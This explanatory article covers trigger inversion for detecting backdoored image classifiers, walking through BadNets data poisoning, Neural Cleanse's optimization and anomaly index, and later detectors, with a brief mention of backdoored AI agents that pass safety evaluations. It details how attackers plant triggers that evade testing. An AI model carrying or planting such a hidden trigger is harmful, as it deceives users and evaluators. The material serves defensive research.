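# Trigger inversion: telling backdoored from clean models by the shape of a synthesized trigger

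## Backdoors, triggers and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has placed in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works normally. To look for a backdoor in a finished model, a defender can use trigger inversion, which runs an optimization to find an input pattern that would act as a trigger. The defender then judges the model by the pattern found. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which are still the easiest case to understand. A small, compact pattern suggests that someone planted a backdoor, while changes scattered over the whole image like noise suggest that nobody did.

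Many organizations run models that they did not train. They buy them from vendors, download them from public repositories or adapt another company's general model, and they can often see little or none of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason why TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concentrated on already trained models. It adds that hidden triggers have not so far turned up in real attacks. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated a new backdoor technique for AI agents. The altered agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations, and Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The researchers warned that companies should worry about the models they build themselves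 as well as those from outside (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*).

### A traffic-sign classifier with a hidden rule

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is the label it assigns. The classifier computes these probabilities through several layers of arithmetic, using numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm works through many pictures with known labels and adjusts the weights step by step to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. Because nobody writes a rule for recognizing a stop sign, a suspicious buyer has no list of rules to check for one that doesn't belong.

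Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced trigger inversion in *Neural Cleanse*. They trained a classifier to tell apart 43 kinds of German traffic sign in colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and planted a backdoor in it. The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, covering 16 of the picture's 1,024 pixels. Without the square, the classifier labelled 96.51% of test pictures correctly. With the square, it gave 97.40% of them the same label, whatever sign they showed. The experimenters had picked that label at random.

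The square is the planted trigger, and the label it forces is the target label. The 97.40% is the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs carrying a trigger that the model assigns to the target label. Papers differ slightly in which inputs they count. *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) leaves out pictures that already show the target class, since these would get the target label anyway. This choice makes little difference with 43 classes, but with ten equally common classes, a trigger that did nothing would still score about 10% if those pictures stayed in.

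The backdoor in the example acts on every kind of sign. An attacker can also make a narrower one, in which the square changes the label of stop signs only. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the broad kind all-to-one and the narrow kind one-to-one in *CEPA*, a paper that presents a backdoor detector. A thorough search for a one-to-one trigger has to cover every pair of original and target labels, so with 43 signs a defender must check 1,806 pairs instead of 43 labels.

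### How poisoned data plants a trigger, and why testing misses it

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that much later work builds on. In this attack, a user outsources training or downloads a trained model, and the trainer is dishonest. The trainer uses data poisoning, adding pictures to the training set that carry the trigger and have the target label regardless of what they show, then trains on the mixture. Because the trigger always appears with the target label, and the training algorithm picks up any regularity that brings the outputs closer to the given labels, the model learns the trigger along with the shapes and colours of real signs.

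The trainer has to produce a model that reaches the user's required accuracy on a validation set the trainer never sees, but gives wrong outputs when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues found this surprisingly easy. On handwritten digits, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error rate on digits without the trigger rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell.

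They then tested American road signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. All three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary pictures, a network without a backdoor averaged 90.0%, compared with 89.3% for the yellow-square network, 87.1% for the bomb network and 90.2% for the flower network. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

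Retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. When the same researchers took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger. The accuracy of a clean network dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Retraining had weakened the backdoor but not removed it, and the Swedish user had no reason to suspect it was there.

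Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test set contains no pictures with the trigger, so accuracy measures only how the model behaves without it. In the example with 43 signs, a clean model of the same design scored 96.83% and the backdoored one 96.51%, a difference of about 40 pictures in a test set of about 12,600. A buyer also has no clean version of the model for comparison. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) concludes that a defender cannot tell from accuracy on clean data alone whether someone has attacked the classifier. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls detection inherently challenging because backdoored language models, too, behave normally under almost all conditions.

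Stamping random patches on the test pictures would not help much. A 4 by 4 colour patch contains 48 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are more than 10¹¹⁵ possible patches, not counting the choice of position. Many backdoors also respond to patches that resemble the planted one, which improves the odds, but hardly enough to make random guessing practical.

### What the defender has to work with

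*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes the setting that work on trigger inversion usually assumes, though details vary. The defender has the trained classifier, including its weights, and an independent set of correctly labelled clean images from every class. The defender does not have the training set and has never seen the trigger, so any evidence of a backdoor must come from the weights. The defender also does not know which label is the target, how many classes the trigger works on, or whether there is a backdoor at all.

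Missing training data is fairly common. In *CEPA*, Li and colleagues mention a company or government that bought a model without any rights to its data, and an old system whose training set has been lost. A defender who had the data could search it for the poisoned pictures, such as stop signs with a white square and the wrong label.

The defender can work with very few clean pictures. The *CEPA* experiments used ten per class, on a task with 5,000 training pictures per class. Ten per class is enough to check whether a candidate pattern consistently changes the label, but far too few for the defender to train a replacement for the suspect model. Wang and colleagues ran their search on the training pictures, though they report that it works about as well on test pictures.

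Access to the weights matters as much as the pictures do, because it lets the defender compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. An optimization can follow these gradients towards a pattern that works as a trigger. *Model X-ray* (2024) lists the need for parameters and gradients as a limitation of *Neural Cleanse* and several of its successors. These methods can't be used when a model's owner offers it only as an online service.

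The defender usually makes an assumption about the attacker as well. Wang and colleagues assume that most labels have no backdoor, reasoning that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will not plant many in one model. This seems plausible, and their method depends on it because it identifies the suspicious label by comparing it with the others.

### Testing the model, as opposed to its data or its inputs

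Trigger inversion happens at test time, meaning that the defender tests the whole model after training, ideally before anyone relies on it. Screening of training data comes earlier and removes suspicious pictures before or during training. Filtering comes later, when the model is in use, and checks one input at a time. STRIP, for instance, blends an incoming picture with several clean ones and compares the model's outputs for the blends. If the outputs hardly vary, the picture probably carries a trigger.

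The terms for these defences can mislead. Li, Xiang and colleagues call inspecting a finished model "post-training" and filtering its inputs "test-time" or "in-flight". *MM-BD* (2022), which presents another detector, also uses "post-training" for inspection and describes filtering as a defence "during inference". Two detectors that different papers call test-time may therefore do quite different jobs.

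Inspecting a model does not by itself catch anyone using a backdoor, but it can produce a synthesized trigger, which a filter can then use to detect inputs that carry the planted trigger. Li, Xiang and colleagues built such a filter. In their main experiments, on small colour photographs in ten classes, it caught more than 94% of the pictures that carried a planted trigger, with no false alarms.

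### Errors that need no attacker inside the model

Models that nobody has tampered with also make mistakes that resemble those caused by a backdoor. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too faint to see, that someone has computed to make the model get that particular input wrong. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. A faint speckle that makes the model read one photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign will generally not work on another photograph, whereas the white square works on nearly all of them.

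It would be convenient if working on many inputs were the mark of a backdoor. Universal perturbations spoil this. A universal perturbation is one change that makes a model misclassify many different inputs, and it can exist in a clean model. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, who coined the term, define it by two conditions. Write k(x) for the label that the model assigns to picture x, and v for the change. Then

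‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first condition limits the size of the change to ξ. The second requires that adding v to a randomly drawn picture changes its label with high probability, where δ is the largest share of pictures whose labels may stay the same. In one experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the change in each colour value to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. For each of six well-known, untampered networks, they found a single perturbation that changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of pictures not used to compute it.

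By definition, a universal perturbation only has to cause a wrong label, while a backdoor trigger forces a particular one. The two are closer than this suggests, because when the researchers checked how one of the networks classified the perturbed pictures, it had assigned most of them to a few dominant labels. Li and colleagues, in *CEPA*, even call universal perturbations a kind of "natural" or "intrinsic" backdoor.

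Finding a pattern that sends many pictures to the same label doesn't show that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues found that when a detector turns up a patch that strongly changes a model's labels, the patch may be a trojan or an adversarial example, and the two behave very much alike. The programme's test team widened the gap between them by training its models to resist adversarial attack, as far as was reasonable. A defender with somebody else's model can't do this and has to look at the pattern itself. The perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed spread faint changes over the entire picture, partly because the search capped the change to any one pixel, while the white square changes only 16 pixels, at full strength. Trigger inversion assumes that this difference will still show when the search starts without knowing what the trigger looks like, or whether there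 is one.

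## How a trigger is synthesized by optimization

For each of a model's labels, Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) searches for the smallest change to the defender's clean pictures that makes the model assign that label to nearly all of them. Later detectors replace parts of this procedure, but most keep its outline.

### The mask, the pattern and the stamping formula

A synthesized trigger consists of a mask and a pattern. The mask, m, holds one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the trigger changes that pixel. The pattern, Δ, holds the colours that the trigger puts there. Stamping the trigger on a picture x gives a new picture:

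x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The formula applies to each pixel separately. For example, a pixel might have brightness 100, on a scale of 0 to 255, where the pattern is white (255). A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel at 100, and a value of 1 turns it white. A value of 0.2 gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131, a slightly brighter grey.

The planted square in the traffic-sign model has the same form. Its mask is 1 on 16 pixels and 0 on the other 1,008, and its pattern is white. An attacker's mask usually contains only zeros and ones. The defender's search also allows values in between, because it follows gradients, which requires a mask that can change by small amounts. With only zeros and ones, the defender would have to choose among 2¹⁰²⁴ possible masks without gradients to guide the search.

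The continuous mask can lead to false alarms. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, compared Neural Cleanse with their own search, which draws masks of zeros and ones at random. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Neural Cleanse tended to return faint masks and wrongly flagged 8 of 50 clean models, while the other search wrongly flagged 2 of 50. Dong and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the continuous mask, because it sometimes allows the search to reach a small mask total for an ordinary label with a faint smear that looks nothing like a real trigger.

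### What the search minimizes

For a tested label yₜ, the search adjusts m and Δ to make the following quantity as small as possible, taken over the clean pictures:

ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ·‖m‖₁

Here f(x′) is the model's output on a stamped picture. The classification loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which for one picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the tested label. The loss is about 3.8 when that probability is 1 in 43 and about 0.01 when it is 99%.

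The second term penalizes the size of the mask, measured by its L1 norm, ‖m‖₁, which is the sum of all the mask values. The planted white square has a norm of 16, but so do 160 scattered pixels at one-tenth strength, because the norm doesn't depend on where the pixels lie. Some later detectors add penalties on shape for this reason.

The weight λ sets how much classification loss one unit of mask is worth. Its effect is easiest to see for a single grey pixel in one picture. Write g for the rate at which the classification loss rises as the stamped pixel gets brighter. From the stamping formula, the whole objective changes at the rate

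- g·(Δ − x) + λ as the mask value m increases, and
- g·m as the pattern value Δ increases.

Suppose a white pixel in the bottom right corner pushes the model towards the tested label. Then g is negative there and Δ − x is positive, so their product is negative. As long as the product is larger in magnitude than λ, the search raises the mask value. Where a pixel contributes little to the label, λ is larger and the search lowers the mask value. λ pushes a mask value of 0.05 down as strongly as one of 0.9, so in principle it removes useless pixels completely, whereas a penalty on squared values would mostly make them faint.

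The right λ varies with the model and label. If it is too low, the search returns a trigger far larger than necessary, or if too high, a tiny mask that doesn't work. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search to keep the share of clean pictures that receive the tested label above 99%. They found that detection did not depend much on the exact threshold.

### One label from start to finish

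The rules for adjusting λ are in *visualizer.py*, part of the method's publicly released code (Wang, 2018). For the target label of the traffic-sign model, they work roughly as follows. The intermediate sizes are invented for illustration, but the final size is the published result.

The search starts from a random mask and random colours. The mask values average 0.5, so the norm is about 512, and a stamped picture looks like a road sign behind heavy static. At this stage λ is zero, so the program minimizes only the classification loss. For each batch of 32 pictures, it stamps the pictures, computes the loss and its gradients, and slightly adjusts all 1,024 mask values and 3,072 colour values to lower the loss. One step of the search covers many batches.

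Before long, 99% of the stamped pictures get the target label. The trigger is still enormous because the objective doesn't yet penalize its size. After ten consecutive steps at 99% or better, the program raises λ from zero to, say, 0.001. With a mask norm of 500, the size term now adds 0.5 to the objective, while the classification loss adds about 0.01. Nearly all further improvement therefore has to come from shrinking the mask.

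Over the next steps, the norm falls to 200. The model still assigns the target label, so after another ten successful steps the program multiplies λ by 1.5, to 0.0015, and later to 0.00225. The static clears from most of the picture and becomes concentrated in the bottom right corner. Then the norm drops to 11 and the success rate falls to 96%, because the mask has lost pixels that the backdoor needs. After ten steps in a row with a success rate below 99%, the program divides λ by about 1.84, and the mask grows back a little.

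The search continues, with λ rising after successes and falling after failures. The program keeps the smallest mask that has reached 99%. It stops once λ has moved in both directions and 20 steps have passed without shrinking the best mask by more than 1%. For this model and label, Wang and colleagues ended with a norm of 14.71.

If no mask reaches 99%, the program returns the last one it tried. A defender should therefore check a synthesized trigger's success rate before drawing conclusions from its size.

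The defender doesn't know the target label, so they then repeat the search for the other 42 labels. A norm of 14.71 has to be compared with these results because the amount of change that makes a model mistake one sign for another depends on the pictures and the model. Neural Cleanse compares them using an anomaly index, which measures how far a label's trigger size lies from the median.

Detectors still normally search label by label. According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), otherwise different detectors share the method of solving an optimization problem for each class and looking for a class whose result is a clear outlier. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm, a scanner from the TrojAI programme, saves computation by taking into account how fast each label's trigger is shrinking.

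### Why the planted trigger limits the size of the smallest one

Wang and colleagues justify the search by arguing that a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target label. They imagine a model with three labels, A, B and C, whose images lie along a line in that order. In a clean model, an image of class C has to cross all of B's region before the model labels it A. A backdoor targeting A adds a second direction that depends only on the trigger, and a short move in that direction takes an image from anywhere on the line to A.

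Write δ(all→t) for the smallest change that turns every input into label t, and |T| for the size of the planted trigger. Then their claim is

δ(all→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all→i) for every other label i.

The left-hand part almost follows from the definition of a backdoor. The planted trigger already sends every input to the target label, so the smallest change that does this can't be larger than the trigger and could well be smaller. This holds regardless of what the trigger looks like or how the attacker planted it.

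The right-hand part is an assumption. Wang and colleagues reason that an attacker who wants to avoid notice keeps the trigger small, and that ordinary labels have no comparable shortcut, but either claim may be false for a given model.

Even the limit in the left-hand part is only approximate if the planted trigger misses the 99% success rate required in the search, as the white square did on the test pictures of traffic signs. The limit also applies only to the smallest trigger that exists. A search that gets stuck can return a much larger one and miss the backdoor, so the quality of the optimization matters a good deal.

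### Planted and synthesized triggers side by side

Wang and colleagues knew what the planted triggers looked like, so they could compare them with the ones the search returned. They trained four of their six backdoored models on poisoned data, with a white square as the trigger. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the inventors of a different attack. In that attack, the attacker picks certain neurons (the units that make up a network's layers), designs a trigger that activates them strongly, and retrains the model to connect them with the target label.

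| Model | Task | Planted mask norm | Synthesized mask norm | Overlap of most important neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | Faces of 1,283 people | 25 | 22.79 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | Faces of 65 people | 576 | 171.11 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | Faces of 2,622 people | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.10 |
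| Trojan Watermark | Faces of 2,622 people | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.12 |

All six synthesized triggers were smaller than the planted ones, which is consistent with the shortcut argument. In the four models with poisoned data, the synthesized trigger appeared in the same place as the white square and looked roughly like it. But on the digits and on PubFig some of the square's pixels were missing, and in the colour models many pixels were not white. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour during training, so a slightly different pattern can work better than the original. They also point to the penalty on size, which removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. On PubFig, the search reached its success target with a trigger whose norm was 30% of the planted trigger's.

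Dong and colleagues found the same thing with very small triggers on CIFAR-10. For planted triggers of one, four and nine pixels, Neural Cleanse returned average norms of 0.59, 1.51 and 2.26. The norm of 0.59 for a single-pixel trigger means that the model responds even when the trigger is only partly mixed in. Some synthesized triggers also differed from the planted ones in position, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that a backdoored model learns a range of triggers from the one it was trained on.

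The synthesized and planted triggers differed most clearly in the two Trojan models. For Trojan Square, the synthesized trigger has less than a tenth of the planted trigger's norm, lies in a different part of the picture and looks nothing like the original. According to Wang and colleagues, an attack that retrains chosen neurons inevitably disturbs others, which lets many different patterns set off the backdoor. The search returns the smallest of these that it can find.

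To see whether the original and synthesized triggers at least work in the same way, Wang and colleagues examined the second-to-last layer of the models. They picked out the 1% of neurons most relevant to the backdoor, which are enough to keep the attack working when every other neuron in the layer is set to zero. These neurons were on average three to seven times as active on pictures with the synthesized trigger as on clean pictures, including in the Trojan models. They write in their slides that both triggers "fire similar neurons".

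That summary overstates the result for the Trojan models. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each trigger, took the top 1% from each ranking, and divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either. This overlap, given in the last column of the table, was at least 0.58 in the models with poisoned data but only about 0.1 in the Trojan models. There, the synthesized trigger activates neurons that the planted one uses, but it depends mostly on others.

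The difference between the synthesized trigger and the planted one matters to a defender who wants to repair the model. Wang and colleagues tried to disable the backdoor in Trojan Square by switching off neurons that responded to the synthesized trigger. With 30% of the layer's neurons off, the synthesized trigger worked on only 10.1% of pictures, but the planted one still worked on 87.3%. A defender who tested the repair with only the synthesized trigger would have thought the model nearly safe. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target label, in a traffic-sign model. One run of the search found only one of them.

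Trigger inversion finds a pattern that works as a trigger on the model. This pattern may closely resemble the attacker's, as on the traffic signs, or share little with it beyond the target label. It is often enough to tell whether the model has a backdoor, since any unusually small trigger for one label suggests the shortcut, but it is much weaker evidence of what the attacker did.

### A search without a mask

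Multiplying the mask by the pattern makes the optimization harder because, of the two rates given earlier, the one for the colour depends on the mask value and the one for the mask depends on the colour. The colour's rate gives almost no information about which colour would help when a pixel's mask value is close to zero, and the mask's rate gives almost no information about whether to raise the mask when the colour is close to what the picture already shows. A useful pixel can therefore stay switched off because its colour is wrong.

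In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) traced two faults of Neural Cleanse to this multiplication. The search gets stuck in local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment improves, although better ones exist. It also leaves many tiny mask values that it can't remove. On a clean CIFAR-10 model, they used Neural Cleanse to search for a trigger that would turn aeroplanes into dogs. The result altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them very slightly, and worked on 66% of pictures. As they deleted the faintest changes, the success rate began to drop quickly once about 150 pixels remained.

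Their version has no mask. Each pixel value gets two adjustable numbers, b₊ for brightening and b₋ for darkening:

x′ = clip( x + ½(tanh(b₊) + 1)·255 − ½(tanh(b₋) + 1)·255 )

where "clip" cuts off anything below 0 or above 255. The function ½(tanh(b) + 1) is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at 0 on the left, rises in the middle and is nearly flat at 1 on the right. A pixel can settle on the left, where the trigger leaves it alone, or on the right, where the trigger changes it as much as possible. The size penalty adds up similar curves over all pixels.

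Two curves are necessary because a single curve running from full darkening to full brightening would be steepest at "no change", so the search could hardly settle there. With separate curves, "no change" lies on a flat stretch of both, so the search can leave most pixels alone and still bring one back into the trigger later if that helps.

Tao and colleagues plotted the objective around the best solution for both methods. The surface for Neural Cleanse had several dips where a search could get stuck, while theirs sloped smoothly to the lowest point. On the aeroplanes, their search found a trigger of only 39 pixels that worked on 83% of pictures.

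Tao and colleagues also compared the methods on a clean model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using eight pairs of original and target classes. Neural Cleanse changed around 26,000 pixels in most cases, about half the picture, while the new method changed between 432 and 822. On pictures that the search hadn't used, the new method's triggers had an average success rate of 62%, compared with 42% for Neural Cleanse. Counting pixels is somewhat unfair to Neural Cleanse, which minimizes the sum of the mask values, not the number of pixels changed. But its faint changes do contribute to the success rate. On CIFAR-10, when Tao and colleagues trimmed the Neural Cleanse triggers to the size of their own, the average success rate fell from 66% to 40%, compared with 78% for theirs.

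These models were all clean, so the result makes it harder to judge a model by how its trigger looks. Some of the variation in a Neural Cleanse result comes from the search and would disappear with a better search. A defender can't compare the size of a trigger from one method with the typical sizes from another.

A better optimizer does not automatically make a better detector. When Tao and colleagues put their search into K-Arm, K-Arm's accuracy on 300 TrojAI models rose by 2%, from a level already close to 90%. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, later tested many detectors on the same collections of models. On CIFAR-10 models with backdoors from poisoned data, Neural Cleanse told backdoored from clean models with 76.4% accuracy, and Tao and colleagues' method did so with 74.0%. On six sets of TrojAI models, their method beat Neural Cleanse only on the first. This is probably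 because a better search also finds smaller triggers for ordinary labels, while detection depends on how much smaller the target label's trigger is than theirs.

### Searching without clean pictures

The search requires clean pictures to stamp with the trigger, which some defenders don't have. The number required varies. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, recovered a planted polygon from a TrojAI model using one clean picture, after making the classifier less sensitive to small disturbances.

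*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposes making substitute pictures from the model itself, a process known as model inversion. For each label t, the method adjusts an artificial picture x to minimize 1 − f(x; t), where f(x; t) is the probability that the model gives to that label. Extra terms can impose other requirements on the picture. The result is a set of pictures that the model assigns to known classes, though they need not look like real photographs.

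DeepInspect also changes how the search produces triggers. Instead of optimizing one mask and pattern per label, it trains a second network, the generator, which takes in random noise z and a label t and outputs a trigger G(z, t). The method adds this trigger to a substitute picture and feeds the sum to the suspect model, whose weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the generator to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

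- The first is high when the model fails to assign label t to the stamped picture.
- The second is meant to keep the model from telling stamped pictures apart from unstamped ones.
- The third is max(0, ‖G(z, t)‖₁ − threshold), which penalizes a trigger only for the part of its size above a limit that the defender chooses.

Chen and colleagues set the weights so that the triggers succeed at least 95% of the time. A single generator then produces triggers for all labels. The defender looks for a label whose triggers are unusually small, much as in Neural Cleanse.

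Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign models with square triggers of various sizes. DeepInspect detected every backdoor, while Neural Cleanse missed three, with planted squares of 2 by 2, 12 by 12 and 16 by 16 pixels. But they ran Neural Cleanse on the same substitute pictures, not on the real ones it was designed for. With clean data, they found the two methods about equally good, so DeepInspect's advantage seems to lie in working with poor pictures.

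Dong and colleagues point out that substitute pictures can mislead the search if the model assigns most of them to one class, say "yield", before they are stamped. Few pictures then need to change class, so a search for a "yield" trigger returns a tiny one whether or not the model has a backdoor. The pictures therefore have to be spread across all classes. For CIFAR-10, they generated 100 pictures per class, starting from random noise, and detected backdoors as accurately as with 10,000 real test pictures (97.5% in both cases). Noise worked badly for the larger ImageNet pictures, so they used an image generator.

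They also dispute DeepInspect's description of itself as "black-box", meaning that it needs only the model's outputs, because training the generator requires gradients from the suspect model. Their own search uses no gradients. It treats each mask value as the probability that a pixel belongs to the trigger, draws 50 random masks, and shifts the probabilities towards the masks that gave a lower objective. It handles colours similarly. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) also searches using only the model's outputs, starting from broad templates of known attacks and optimizing a smoothed version of the attack success rate.

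*CLIP-Inspector* and DISTIL depart further from the original method. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines adapted versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using unlabelled pictures unrelated to the model's task. It still runs one search per class, but it caps the change to any pixel value at 4 out of 255 and looks for the change with the strongest effect. Neural Cleanse instead fixes the effect and minimizes the size of the change.

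DISTIL builds its triggers with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the suspect model's gradients steer the picture towards the tested label and away from another class. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that freely optimizing every pixel tends to produce adversarial noise, which fools clean and backdoored models alike, and that a generator trained on ordinary images is less prone to this. When they optimized the pixels directly, without the diffusion model, accuracy on the last of their TrojAI sets fell from 80.4% to 57.4%, even though the pixel search had clean pictures to work with. DISTIL judges a trigger by how far it moves the model's predictions towards the tested label when added to pictures that played no part in the search, rather than by its size.

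## Judging a synthesized trigger by its size

The search produces one synthesized trigger per label, and the defender has to decide whether any of them is evidence of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, uses size alone and treats a label as suspicious if its trigger is much smaller than the triggers for the model's other labels.

The L1 norm ignores where the changed pixels lie, so a small norm doesn't show that a trigger is compact. To check whether it is, a defender has to look at the trigger or measure its shape separately.

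### The outlier test

To decide what counts as "much smaller", Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. The defender first finds the median of all the norms, then the distance of each norm from that median. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of a label with norm n is

index = |n − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

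The constant 1.4826 converts the MAD into a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, half of the values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. An index of 2 then means a label's norm lies two standard deviations from the median.

Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. Unusually large triggers also get a high index, but they only mean that the label is hard to force, which is no sign of a shortcut.

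Suppose a model has ten labels, with these mask norms:

12, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66, 68, 70, 74

The median is 62, halfway between 61 and 63. The distances from it are 50, 7, 4, 2, 1, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 12, and their median is 5, so the estimated standard deviation is 1.4826 × 5, or about 7.4. The first label has an index of 50/7.4, about 6.7, and the test flags it. The label with norm 74 has an index of 1.6. If its norm were 90, its index would be 3.8, but the test would still not flag it.

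If the 12 were 45 instead, the median and the MAD would stay the same, and the index of the first label would fall to 17/7.4, about 2.3. The test would still flag the label, although 45 is not far below 55 and nothing else about the label is remarkable. This modest gap looks large because the other nine norms happen to lie close together. Conversely, if the estimated standard deviation is more than half the median, no label can reach an index of 2, however small its trigger, because no norm can be below zero.

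The ordinary mean and standard deviation would do worse on the original ten norms. The small norm pulls the mean down to 58.7 and inflates the standard deviation to 17.4, so it is only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. *CLIP-Inspector* nevertheless uses the mean and standard deviation, with a default cut-off of 2, to compare classes by how well their triggers work. With K classes, no class can be more than √(K − 1) standard deviations from the mean. The maximum is 3 with ten classes and about 1.7 with four, so with four classes no class can reach the cut-off.

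### What the original experiments found

Wang and colleagues ran the test on their six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had a label with an index above 3, while no label in any clean model reached 2. In each backdoored model, the target label's trigger was also much smaller than any other label's trigger. The sample is small, though, and includes only five different clean models because the two Trojan models share one clean counterpart.

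The test was less accurate at identifying individual labels. In four of the backdoored models, it flagged only the target label. In the YouTube Face model, which recognizes 1,283 people, it also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor, and in Trojan Square it also flagged one such label.

Wang and colleagues don't see the extra flags as a practical problem. They argue that these labels really are easier to force than the rest, which a user may want to know, and that patching them along with the target label reduced accuracy by less than 1%. This is a fair answer for a defender who plans to repair the model anyway, but it is less helpful to one who wants to know what an attacker did, since 23 of the 24 labels flagged in the face model belong to people the attacker never targeted.

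Running the full search on all 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours, while a faster version took 1.3. The faster version stops the search after about ten steps, when the ranking of labels has mostly settled. It then finishes the search only for the 100 labels with the smallest triggers and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the spread of trigger sizes. The target label's index hardly changed (3.92 instead of 3.91), but the number of wrongly flagged labels fell from 23 to 9. The number of wrong flags evidently depends a good deal on how the defender runs the test.

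Later comparisons have been less favourable to Neural Cleanse. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) reports that it ranked the right target label first in only 35.1% of backdoored models, compared with 79.6% for K-Arm. Two of the three kinds of trigger tested blend into or warp the whole picture, and a search for small masks handles these badly. The paper also presents a rival method, and poor tuning can lower a baseline's score. Even so, the figure for Neural Cleanse is far below its original results.

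### Why the 95% cannot be taken literally

Wang and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and they take an index above 3 to indicate a more than 99.7% probability that the model is backdoored. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) makes the stronger claim that any model with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being backdoored.

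These percentages come from the normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the centre and 99.7% within three. They measure how rarely an ordinary label would fall so far from the centre, not the probability that a model has a backdoor, which also depends on how common backdoors are.

Another difficulty is that the percentages apply to one label, but a model has many. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, which would be about 29 of the face model's 1,282 ordinary labels. The test wrongly flagged 23, which looks roughly like what chance would produce.

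The clean face model doesn't fit this explanation. It has the same 1,283 labels, so if its norms were independent draws from a normal distribution, about 29 of them should have had an index above 2 at the small end, but none did. The probability of that is 0.977 to the power of 1,283, or about 1 in 7 trillion. The Trojan models are also hard to reconcile with a normal distribution, under which about 60 of their 2,622 labels would be wrongly flagged. The test wrongly flagged one in Trojan Square and none in Trojan Watermark, although Wang and colleagues used the version that needs less computation there, which estimates the spread from a selection of labels.

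The norms are evidently not normally distributed, at least in these models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distribution is asymmetric and can't go below zero, and they cite statistical work showing that the MAD still measures spread in such cases. That work justifies using the MAD but not the 95% figure. An index of 3.9 means that a trigger is unusually small for its model, but it can't be converted into a probability without knowing how the norms of clean models are distributed.

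### Thresholds that take the number of labels into account

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, point out that any fixed threshold will eventually cause false alarms as the number of comparisons grows, because the most extreme of many ordinary values tends to be very extreme. They raise the threshold with the number of comparisons N:

θ = Φ⁻¹( (1 − β)^(1/N) )

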